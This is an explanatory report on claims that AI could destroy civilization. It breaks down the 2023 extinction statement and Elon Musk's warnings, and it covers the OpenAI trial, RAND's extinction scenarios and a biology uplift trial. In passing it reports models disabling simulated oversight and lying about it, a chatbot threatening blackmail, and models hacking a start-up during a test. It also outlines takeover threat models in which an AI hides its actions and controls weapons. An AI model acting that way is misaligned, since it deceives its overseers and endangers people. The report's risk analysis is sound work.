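# Claims that AI could destroy civilization: what public figures have said and what evidence supports them

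## What exactly do the warnings claim?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as writing, programming and planning. Some of the people who build it have said publicly that more advanced versions could end civilization or kill everyone. Elon Musk spoke in 2023 of "civilization destruction". That May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told the BBC that 10% was a "not unreasonable estimate" of the chance that humanity dies out, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

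Most such statements are informal warnings, made in an interview, a post or a speech without a full argument, defined terms or cited evidence. An informal warning may still be true, but two people can interpret it as different predictions and then argue over evidence for two different things.

### Four outcomes that people run together

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of a great war or pandemic, whether or not civilization recovers. The Spanish flu and the two world wars were catastrophes in this sense, and organized society survived all three. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that these events "scarcely register" on a graph of world population over the past century.

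Civilizational destruction is the lasting collapse of organized society, which some people could survive. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment in which the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Today, the 99% war would leave about 80 million survivors out of eight billion people. Governments, trade and electricity might vanish for centuries, so the war could well destroy civilization, but humanity would not be extinct. Parfit believed most people see the biggest difference as the one between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between the two wars mattered far more, because the Earth should stay habitable for another billion years and survivors could still have a future on it.

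Extinction risk is the risk that every human dies. Existential risk also includes the risk of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as permanent loss of control over its future. If AI systems came to run the world's governments and armies, and people lived in comfort but could never again overrule them, that would be an existential catastrophe even though everyone was alive and society still functioned. A collapse of society that lasted 500 years and ended in full recovery would count as civilizational destruction but not as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom thinks one might expect survivors to rebuild even after a total collapse, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain why survivors would fail to rebuild.

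Existential risk includes extinction, so a person's estimate of existential risk should be at least as high as their estimate of extinction, and it may be much higher. Reporting an existential risk estimate as an extinction estimate can therefore overstate the chance they give to human extinction.

### The five parts of a warning

A complete warning has an outcome, a cause, a condition, a period and a probability. Here is an invented example: if a company builds superintelligence before anyone can reliably control it, there is a 5% chance that the system will kill every human within the following ten years, because it pursues a goal that people obstruct. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Hardly anyone gives all five parts in an interview, but a listener can ask for the missing ones.

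The cause is the part of a warning that speakers most often reduce to "AI". It can be misuse, in which people deliberately do harm with AI's help, or misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, gives a small example of misalignment. Researchers trained a game-playing system to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the system still went to the old spot. It had learned to go there, which had worked in training, rather than to collect the coin.

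Misalignment matters more in an AI agent, an AI model that uses software tools to take a series of actions toward a goal, with little or no human direction at each step. An agent with a bad aim can act on it directly, without needing a person to carry out its suggestions as a chatbot would. The feared result is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. Bengio and colleagues say this would require three things together: systems able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Specifying all three in detail would produce a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a harm would happen, including who or what causes it, by what means, and what fails to stop it.

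Risk estimates depend on which causes they include. The essay *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* gives a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, and perhaps an 8% chance that AI leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. A reader who saw only the 2.6% figure would greatly underestimate the author's concern.

A warning also has to specify when the catastrophe might happen. The philosopher Hilary Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity cannot last forever, because the universe will one day run out of usable energy. People fear that extinction will come early. Much of the disagreement about dates comes from different expectations about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes their successors more capable, so progress accelerates. Someone who expects this process to be fast will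 speak of years rather than decades.

Many people in the field use the term P(doom) for their own stated probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster, often without defining the outcome or the period. Such a figure is not a frequency, because there are no past cases of superintelligence to count. Bostrom treats probability here as the confidence a reasonable observer should have given the available evidence. He gives the example of a cave that may hold a hungry lion, which is unsafe for someone who can't tell whether it is empty, even if it is.

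### The sentence of May 2023

The best-known warning is the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released on May 30, 2023. It is one sentence long: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

The statement is impressive mainly for who signed it. The signatories include Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Other signatories include Bill Gates, a US congressman, and specialists in climate and nuclear weapons. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says that the organizers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, and that no leaders of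 Meta had signed. The reporter Kevin Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 names on the day of release. He noted that Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton and Bengio and led Meta's AI research at the time, had not signed. TIME's article *Dan Hendrycks* later put the total above 500.

The sentence specifies only one of the five parts, the outcome, which is extinction. It gives the cause as "from AI", which covers both misuse and misalignment, and states no condition, period or probability. It compares the risk with nuclear war as a priority, which doesn't imply a probability, because a very unlikely disaster can deserve priority if it is bad enough. But the headline of the organizers' own press release put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a claim about the size of the danger that the signatories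 had not made.

The statement was deliberately short. According to its preamble, people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct text could open up discussion and let worried experts see how many others shared their concern. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the aim was to unite experts who might disagree about specific risks or remedies. He said a long list of proposals "dilutes the message". A commenter on *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs Top Academics*, the announcement on the forum LessWrong, wrote that saying little was essential to getting so many signatures.

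The sentence attracted signatories who disagreed about the risk. The journalist Mark Sullivan, in *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?*, quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects AI to kill everyone unless the world makes a desperate effort to prevent it. Yudkowsky said he had signed because the sentence sounds true both to people who share his view and to people who think the problem is more or less under control, making it "a tent large enough to include me". The security expert Bruce Schneier also signed, but two days after the release he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI threatened human extinction, the only part of the claim the sentence specifies. He had signed because he grouped AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons, and he admitted that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction".

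The statement is good evidence that many leading figures wanted the subject taken seriously in 2023. It can't show what they expected to happen, so we can't use the number of signatures to measure how many people think extinction is likely.

Other warnings leave out different details. The table breaks down the statement and three others. One is the thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as a critic summarizes it. The other two are remarks from September 2026, one by Hinton and one by Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who announced at the time that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team.

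| Warning | Outcome | Cause | Condition | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of 2023 (Center for AI Safety) | extinction | "from AI" | – | – | – |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (*Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*) | everyone dies | the AI itself | if anyone builds superintelligence | "probably soon" | close to certain |
| Christiano (Semafor) | irreversible loss of control; most people could die | AI beyond human control | – | "very near term" | "meaningful" |
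| Hinton (Semafor) | extinction | AI | – | – | 10% |

Christiano's row shows how reporting can make a warning stronger. Semafor quotes him describing an existential outcome in which most people might die, but its headline presents him as reaffirming a warning of human extinction.

### Why the condition matters

Consider an invented forecaster who says that superintelligence, if someone builds it, has a 20% chance of causing human extinction. That is a conditional probability: it applies only in the world where the condition comes true. Suppose the same forecaster sees a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2040. Then:

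chance of extinction by this route = 50% × 20% = 10%

The 2040 date applies only to building superintelligence; the disaster could come later. The 10% covers only this route to extinction. The forecaster might also see a 4% chance that AI causes extinction in some other way if nobody builds superintelligence by 2040. That would add 50% × 4% = 2%, making the unconditional probability that AI causes extinction 12%.

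One newspaper could now report this forecaster's view as "20%" and another as "12%", and readers would think two experts disagreed. Readers can just as easily mistake disagreement for agreement. A second forecaster might see a 20% chance that anyone builds superintelligence by 2040 and a 50% chance that it kills everyone if they do. The product is again 10%, but the first forecaster thinks superintelligence is fairly likely to arrive by then and that humanity would probably survive it, while the second thinks it probably won't arrive by then but would be as likely as not to kill everyone if it did. The two would therefore spend a safety budget very differently.

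Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis is also conditional. Someone could accept it entirely and still have a P(doom) of a few percent because they expect governments to ban the technology.

Some conditions make a claim less informative. A speaker who warns that "AI could destroy civilization if mismanaged" hasn't said how likely mismanagement is or what would count as an example. The claim is also nearly impossible to refute, because the speaker can always credit a good outcome to good management.

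### "Could", "non-trivial" and "will"

The warnings differ greatly in strength. "AI could kill everyone" means only that it is possible, so the statement is true even if the chance is one in a million, and refuting it requires showing that it is impossible. "The risk is non-trivial" means the chance is high enough to deserve attention. How high that is depends on the stakes, since a 1% chance is trivial for rain but not for a plane crash. "AI will kill everyone" means it is close to certain, though the original statement usually includes a condition that people drop when quoting it.

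Listeners don't distinguish very well between claims about what could happen and claims about what probably will. Teigen and Filkukova (2013), in *Can > Will*, found that predictions of what "can" happen tend to describe extreme outcomes, which people nevertheless believe to be probable. A speaker who says what AI could do may be describing an extreme possibility while the audience hears a forecast.

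The word "will" is also less firm than it looks. In experiments described by Juanchich et al., people saw a range of outcomes and completed a sentence about them. When asked what "will" happen, they tended to choose the lowest outcome in the range, which had only a 5–10% chance of occurring, although the word conveys a chance near 100%. For "unlikely", which people typically use for chances of 10–40%, they picked outcomes above the top of the range, which had never occurred. It is therefore better to ask speakers for a percentage than to guess it from their verbs.

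### What can count as evidence

Bostrom observes that humanity has no track record of surviving the dangers new technology brings, and that rigorous statistics can't give precise probabilities for them. Anyone testing a warning has to rely on less direct evidence, which comes in five kinds.

An argument derives the danger from premises. It is the only item on the list that can cover events that have never happened, but one weak premise can make it fail. An experiment tests a single step. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers gave models a goal, told them to achieve it "at all costs", and saw some of them disable simulated oversight mechanisms and then make false statements about having done so. That shows the behaviour can occur under heavy prompting, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use or that it would lead to disaster. Other experiments bear on misuse by measuring uplift,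 the extra ability that access to an AI model gives someone attempting a task, compared with the same person without it.

An incident is an event outside the laboratory. For example, one user of an early version of a leading chatbot reported that it had produced threats of blackmail and hacking. Nobody had intended such output, so the case is evidence of misalignment, but Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether such incidents foreshadow anything worse.

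Surveys and signed statements show what experts believe, but they are evidence of the danger itself only to the extent that experts can judge it well. People who have worked at AI companies may know things that outsiders don't. The value of their testimony depends on how much of this they share, and documents would give outsiders something to check. When Jacob Coxon, a researcher from Anthropic, warned in 2026 that AI could end humanity, a commentator in Fortune (2026) objected that he had offered no screenshots, emails or specific examples of company leaders ignoring signs that they were losing control of the technology.

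## What did Elon Musk mean by "civilization destruction", and what did he offer in support?

Elon Musk, who heads Tesla and SpaceX, warned of "civilization destruction" from AI in an interview with Tucker Carlson, then a Fox News host. Fox aired it in two parts on April 17 and 18, 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and later fallen out with it, and he also used the interview to announce that he would build a rival chatbot.

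### What he told Carlson

In *Elon Musk warns AI could cause ‘civilization destruction’*, CNN's account of the interview, Duffy and Maruf quote Musk as calling AI "more dangerous than, say, mismanaged aircraft design or production maintenance or bad car production". His reason was that AI has "the potential of civilization destruction". He described the probability only as "non-trivial", "however small one may regard" it.

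Musk was comparing worst cases, not claiming that AI was more likely than a faulty car to hurt someone that year. A badly built aircraft can kill several hundred people, and society would survive even a whole industry of badly built cars.

Musk wanted governments to regulate AI as they already regulate cars and aircraft. He told Carlson he was a "big fan" of regulation, according to Associated Press' *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023). His proposed agency would first study AI, then ask the industry for its opinion, and then propose rules. According to NTD's *Musk Warns AI Could Destroy Civilization, Says Google Co-Founder Seeks ‘Digital God’*, he wanted to act soon because if governments wait until "something terrible has happened", the AI "may be in control at that point". This is the best reasoning in the interview. Aviation authorities can learn from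 crashes only because they are still in charge afterward. But the argument assumes that AI could take control, which needs separate support.

Fox's own reports added a condition to Musk's warning. Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson* says he warned of calamity if AI "is not managed properly", and Halon (2023) wrote "if mismanaged" in *Elon Musk warns of AI's impact on elections, calls for US oversight*. Those are the reporters' words. In his own sentence, Musk used "mismanaged" to describe aircraft design and put no condition on the warning about AI.

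### How would it happen?

Carlson asked Musk whether AI could take control, reach a point where nobody could turn it off, and make decisions for people. Musk replied, "Yeah, absolutely" (Hutchison, 2023, *Elon Musk Tells Tucker Carlson AI Could 'Absolutely' Take Control of Civilization*). He also said that this was "definitely where things are headed" (Washington Examiner, 2023). He was therefore nearly certain that AI was on course to take control, but gave only a "non-trivial" chance that it would destroy civilization.

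Asked for specifics, Musk described a superintelligent AI that writes extremely well, keeps working out what persuades people, and manipulates public opinion through Twitter and Facebook. The Daily Wire's *Elon Musk Warns Of Grave Danger That AI Could Pose To Humanity* quotes him as asking, "How would we even know?" He added that even if AI has no agency, people will very likely use it as a tool in elections, according to DP Tribune's *elon musk warns of ai's impact on elections*. That would be misuse, a different risk from losing control of an AI that nobody can turn off. Either could seriously damage a democracy, but Musk did not explain how manipulating the public would end organized society.

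Musk also cited the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. He compared it to a black hole, "because you don't know what happens after that". Uncertainty about the outcome is a reason for caution, but it doesn't support a prediction of destruction.

Here is the claim in the five parts of a complete warning:

| Part | What Musk said | What he left open |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | "civilization destruction" | whether anyone survives, and whether society recovers |
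| Cause | AI that takes control; AI that manipulates opinion | how either one leads to collapse |
| Condition | none | whether regulation would remove the danger or only reduce it |
| Period | none | whether he meant years or centuries |
| Probability | "non-trivial" | any number |

Later in the interview, Musk said that an AI of the right kind would be "unlikely to annihilate humans", so he had extinction in mind too. He seems to use "civilization destruction" and extinction interchangeably, and most likely meant a disaster that kills everyone or nearly everyone. He cites no experiment, incident or study to support the claim in any of the news reports.

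### Before and after 2023

By the time he spoke to Carlson, Musk had been warning about AI for more than eight years. Geier (2014), in *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*, reported that he thought machines might one day wipe out humanity, as they do in films. The spam filter in the headline is a small example of misalignment, in which a system designed only to eliminate spam might find that the best way to do so is to eliminate people. This comes closer to explaining how AI could destroy civilization than anything he told Carlson. Also in 2014, Musk made the remark "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon", which Afifi-Sabet (2026) used as a headline. The metaphor suggests loss of control, since people who summon demons in stories tend to think they can control them, but it gives no reason to expect that outcome with AI.

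In 2018 Musk argued that AI was a greater threat than nuclear weapons, according to IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* (2026). That comparison doesn't establish how large either threat is. In an interview for Axios' *Elon Musk*, he called AI an "existential threat" because digital intelligence will exceed biological intelligence by a wide margin as algorithms and hardware improve, which he said was "obvious." Even if he is right about that, his argument doesn't show that machines will harm people.

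Musk's best-known estimate is a 10–20% chance that AI annihilates humanity, which he gave on a podcast hosted by Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas. The Economist's editor places that conversation in 2025, and IBTimes UK dates the estimate to March of that year. On September 9, 2026, Cruz said on the television show *The View* that Musk had told him the figure. TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) instead dates the podcast to January and quotes Musk as saying there that the annihilation might come in "5 to 10 years". Guénet (2026), in *Pour Elon Musk, l'IA a 10 à 20% de chance de détruire*, covered the same television appearance but gave no deadline, writing that AI might "one day" bring about humanity's disappearance.

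The deadline matters a great deal. If the danger is equal every year, the two ends of Musk's range work out as follows:

10% over ten years: 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.0% a year

20% over five years: 1 − 0.8^(1/5) ≈ 4.4% a year

The higher figure is more than four times the lower one. Because "one day" sets no deadline, the figures can't be converted into an annual rate. Neither TMZ nor Guénet reports how Musk arrived at the estimate.

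Musk was asked about the 10–20% estimate before Cruz repeated it on television. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), published in July, the magazine's editor, Zanny Minton Beddoes, reminded him of the figure and asked whether he had changed his view. He answered that there was still a risk and "it's not zero". When she asked again whether the figure still held, he talked about the heat death of the universe. IBTimes UK wrote that he "maintained" the estimate, and a summary published with a transcript of The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026) makes the same claim. In the exchange, he neither confirmed the number nor withdrew it.

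Musk had become more optimistic, though. He called an "age of amazing abundance" the most likely outcome and guessed that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. He also thought humans were unlikely to still be in control in ten years, arguing that nobody can imagine chimpanzees being in charge of humans. A permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe, so the future Musk now looks forward to includes a loss of control that others warn against. He thinks this future will probably go well if the AI is curious, seeks the truth and cares about people. He relied on intuition for the importance of truth-seeking and curiosity, citing what "my biological neural net tells me".

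Musk said he could see no way to stop AI and had reached a "philosophical conclusion" to look on the bright side. He did not claim to have learned that AI is safer than he had thought. According to The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026), he recorded the interview the day before OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had hacked a start-up during a security test, so his optimism was not a response to that news. At a conference in September, he responded to the same fears by joking that we are all going to die anyway, as TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt* (2026) reported.

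Musk gave his most detailed account of a cause in an October 2026 podcast with his biographer, Walter Isaacson, and he took it from a film. In 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese translation of excerpts, he retells the story of HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL had orders to bring the crew to their destination and to hide the mission's purpose from them. It satisfied both orders by killing the crew and delivering the bodies. Musk concluded that developers who force a model to accept contradictory statements as true may drive it into something like madness. The story illustrates his idea, but it is fiction and so isn't evidence that real systems behave this way.

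On December 1, 2026, he told the magazine *Tablet* that civilization was at its technological peak and that several things could still go wrong. 观察者网's *马斯克：AI失控毁灭人类，可能性并非为零* (2026), the Chinese version, reports him as saying that a global nuclear war would set humanity back for a while, whereas an out-of-control superintelligence might destroy all or almost all people, and that the chance of this is not zero. This clarifies his 2018 comparison by showing that he thinks AI's worst case is worse than a nuclear war's. The summary line of a Russian report, Ведомости's *Маск* (2026), omits this distinction and lists natural disaster, world war and AI together as things that could bring humanity to the brink.

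| Date | Outcome | Period | Chance | Support offered | Whose wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | machines wipe out humanity | – | "may" | spam-filter example | Geier |
| 2018 | worse than nuclear weapons | – | – | none reported | IBTimes UK |
| April 2023 | "civilization destruction" | – | "non-trivial" | comparison with regulated industries | Musk |
| 2025 | annihilation | "5 to 10 years" | 10–20% | none reported | Cruz and TMZ |
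| July 2026 | end of humanity | – | "not zero" | none for the risk itself | outcome from the interviewer, chance from Musk |
| October 2026 | threat to survival | – | still exists | the plot of a film | Chinese translation |
| December 2026 | all or nearly all people die | – | not zero | none reported | Chinese translation |

Musk has described much the same outcome for twelve years. He first expressed its probability with a vague word, then gave a number, and later went back to a vague phrase. The only time frame on record comes from the podcast with Cruz.

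### What the court heard

Musk also gave the warning under oath. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, alleging that its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, betrayed its founding mission as a nonprofit when they turned it into a business. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reported that on Musk's first day of testimony, April 28, 2026, he told a federal jury in Oakland, California, that AI "could kill us all" and that he wanted a future like *Star Trek*'s, not *The Terminator*'s. He also said that OpenAI grew out of a quarrel with Google co-founder Larry Page, who he said had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life.

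This testimony mattered in a lawsuit about a charity's purpose because it was Musk's account of his motives. OpenAI's lawyer suggested a different motive to the jury, "sour grapes" over a lost power struggle. Musk's oath makes it somewhat more likely that he believes what he said, but it is not evidence that he is right.

Two days later, before the jury came in, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers barred Stuart Russell, an expert witness for Musk's side, from discussing "extinction" or "catastrophe", according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Musk's lawyer, Steve Molo, protested that experts all over the world consider the risk real and that "we all could die".

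She reasoned that the legal claims concerned a charitable trust, and that the jury could decide whether OpenAI's leaders had broken their promises without deciding whether AI might kill everyone. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said. She acknowledged that "there are risks, sure," and said a federal court might one day hold a trial on whether AI has damaged humanity.

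A skeptic could point to another of her remarks, that Russell "can testify to the risks I've found credible", which suggests that she found some risks less convincing than others. But she heard no evidence on extinction from either side and did not find that the danger is unreal. The ruling is therefore not a refutation of Musk or evidence of an attempt to hide a proven fact.

Russell did testify, and Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*, an Associated Press article, that he listed discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbot users who spiral into psychosis as risks of AI. He also argued that the "winner take all" race between companies itself threatens humanity. Musk had worked around the judge's guidance when a lawyer asked him to define artificial general intelligence, telling the jury that he had "extreme concerns" about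 AI and that it would be smarter than any human as soon as 2027.

### Why he builds what he warns about

Ortutay and O'Brien report that Gonzalez Rogers also remarked to the lawyers that Musk was building a company "in the exact same space" despite the dangers he described. She meant xAI, which Musk incorporated in Nevada on March 9, 2023, the same month he joined a call for a six-month pause in AI development. GZERO Media's *ok doomer* (2023) noted that xAI released its first model to a group of testers that autumn, around the time Musk discussed AI on stage with the British prime minister. xAI has since merged with SpaceX.

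Musk has explained this in several ways over the years. His oldest explanation is that he helped start OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which he says had most of the world's AI talent, and because Page did not take the danger seriously. He told Carlson that OpenAI had since become too close to Microsoft and that the world therefore needed a third option.

He also claims that his kind of AI would be safer. He called the planned chatbot TruthGPT and said that a "maximum truth-seeking AI" might be "the best path to safety". He argued that a system that wants to understand the universe would find humans too interesting to destroy, just as people have chosen not to exterminate chimpanzees. In 2026 he used chimpanzees again, this time to argue that humans will not stay in charge. If both arguments are right, people would survive but have little say in how they live.

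By 2026 his main explanation was that nobody can stop AI. He told Isaacson that he could either watch the race or take part in it, and that taking part might let him correct the technology's course. He told The Economist that every path seemed to speed AI up, so he could either be sad or join "the club". He also said that even if a stop button existed, people probably shouldn't press it, because abundance is the most likely result. That means he is not only resigned to AI but now thinks its likely benefits are worth the risk.

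Musk himself supplied the best objection to the counterweight argument. He told The Economist that founding OpenAI had unintentionally sped AI up, partly because people who left it started Anthropic, which he now considers the leader in the field. If he is right, he needs to explain why his second safety-minded laboratory won't speed AI up too.

Musk has also changed his proposal for overseeing AI, from a government agency in 2023 to testing by rival companies in July 2026. Under the later proposal, companies, including Chinese ones, would have a week or two to test each other's new models before release, and would alert governments if a developer ignored a serious danger. He doubts that officials without deep technical knowledge can judge a model, and thinks competitors have a strong incentive to expose each other's problems.

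The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* says his optimism "conveniently serves his own interests". Whether a speaker's interests should count against a warning is a separate question, and Musk's interests don't all favor the same position. He was warning about AI more than eight years before xAI existed, and he says he used his only private meeting with President Obama to argue for regulating AI.

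### What evidence could settle

Musk's forecasts that AI will be smarter than any human by 2027, and smarter than all humans together by about 2031, can be checked when those years arrive. His talk of an AI that nobody can turn off implies a system that resists correction or gets around restrictions, and laboratory tests and real incidents can show whether AI systems already do this. Researchers can also measure how well AI changes people's minds, and whether training a model to be curious and truthful makes it safer.

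Musk has never supplied a threat model explaining how an AI in control would lead to the death of the population, though other people have tried. His 10–20% estimate can at least be compared with other experts' estimates, but his claim that the risk is "not zero" is too weak for any test to refute.

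## By what means could AI cause harm on that scale?

AI could destroy civilization only through some process that kills a great many people or permanently takes away their control over their future. Most of the candidates are old dangers, such as nuclear war, epidemics and dictatorship, that AI might make easier to bring about. Researchers can study each one without first deciding whether a person or an AI system would start it.

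Each way AI could cause harm on that scale involves several steps that must all succeed, and researchers have tested some of those steps separately. The harm can't be more likely than the least likely step, so that step deserves the most attention.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

RAND, an American research organization best known for its cold war work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, doubted that AI could wipe out humanity and tried to prove themselves wrong. They hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for a counterexample in nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate climate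 change.

They narrowed the question in two ways. They counted only the death of every human, excluding lesser catastrophes such as the collapse of society. They also asked only whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, and left open whether it would try. Their findings therefore can't settle whether AI could cause "civilization destruction", because a much smaller disaster would be enough for that.

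They concluded that nuclear war would probably not cause extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, Vermeer writes, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. People live too far apart for the warheads to hit them all, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland. Burning the most fuel-dense places on Earth would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The result would still be "cataclysmic", and the finding does not rule out Parfit's case of a war that kills 99% of people.

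Disease seemed more capable of causing extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. To reduce the survivors to 5,000, an attacker would have to kill more than 99% of them, and many would be hiding from the disease. The researchers thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that was nearly 100% lethal, and that AI could help spread it around the world quickly. The main obstacle was reaching communities that had cut themselves off. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the study at length, the researchers could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but they could not rule it out.

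Deliberate climate change was the hardest case for the paper's hypothesis. Extra carbon dioxide would not kill everyone, because people could move toward the poles. But industry can make far more potent greenhouse gases, which stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic that people produce each year, would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The obstacle would be organizing chemical production on a huge scale and hiding its purpose from international monitors. The paper called this "a true extinction threat" but found it "unclear how AI might be instrumental" in it.

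Vermeer's team thought an AI could carry out any of these plans only if it met four conditions. First, it would have to aim to cause extinction. Second, it would have to control the relevant physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants. Third, it would have to persuade people to help it and keep its actions hidden. Fourth, it would have to keep running without people to maintain it, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society had begun to collapse. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps without meaning to.

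The last requirement protects much better against extinction than against collapse. If an epidemic killed most of the technicians who run power stations and data centers, the AI would probably shut down before it could find the survivors, but civilization might be gone by then. A human attacker who wanted only to cause as much death as possible would not need an AI that could outlast humanity.

Collapse could also lead to extinction later. The RAND report notes that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, and that an attacker could combine methods, such as using nuclear weapons on places an epidemic had spared. These risks are a reason to be less confident than Bostrom that survivors would rebuild.

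*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, rejects the assumption that an AI would have to work in secret against people who are still in charge. It argues that an AI that had already taken control could order some people to kill the others and would have no reason to hurry. The reply cites historical genocides as evidence that a ruler can kill a population with simple technology. They are good evidence for mass killing but weaker evidence for extinction, because no genocide has come close to killing everyone and the perpetrators generally expected to survive. If the reply is right, whether an AI takes control matters much more than which weapons it uses.

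### Engineered disease

Starting an epidemic that kills tens of millions of people is far easier than achieving the goal RAND studied. An attacker still has to acquire or design a pathogen, produce it, turn it into a weapon and release it. AI models can help with the knowledge this takes, and they outscore experts on some written tests of laboratory biology. Laboratory work also depends on practical skill, which is harder to get from text.

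*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI gives beginners that skill. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, without being told which methods or materials to use.

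The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance alone could easily produce a difference that small.

The AI group did somewhat better on parts of the work. In growing cells, for example, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a gap just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show careful handling.

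The result is reassuring about the beginners and models that took part, but it is weak evidence that AI gives no help at all. Before the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. So few people in either group finished that the trial had, by the researchers' calculation, only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

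The trial also differed from a real attack in ways that could make it overstate or understate the risk. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, while an attacker would have to set one up without attracting attention. They also did the tasks separately and never had to combine them into one project. But a real attacker might be a trained biologist, who could spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions. The models tested are also more than a year old now, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

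Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The safeguards were precautions and don't mean that the companies had observed such help.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known weapons and a higher one for novel ones. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance notice of a sudden jump in ability.

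The higher threshold matters most for extinction, since the nearly 100% lethal combination that RAND imagined would have to be designed. A known disease could still cause a catastrophe. In both cases a company is assessing its own product, and nobody can safely test the full chain of steps.

### Cyberattack

A cyberattack would have to do a great deal of physical damage to threaten civilization. It would need to shut down services that people can't live without for long, such as electricity and water, in many places at once, and keep them down until society failed. Recent tests mainly cover the first step, breaking into computer systems.

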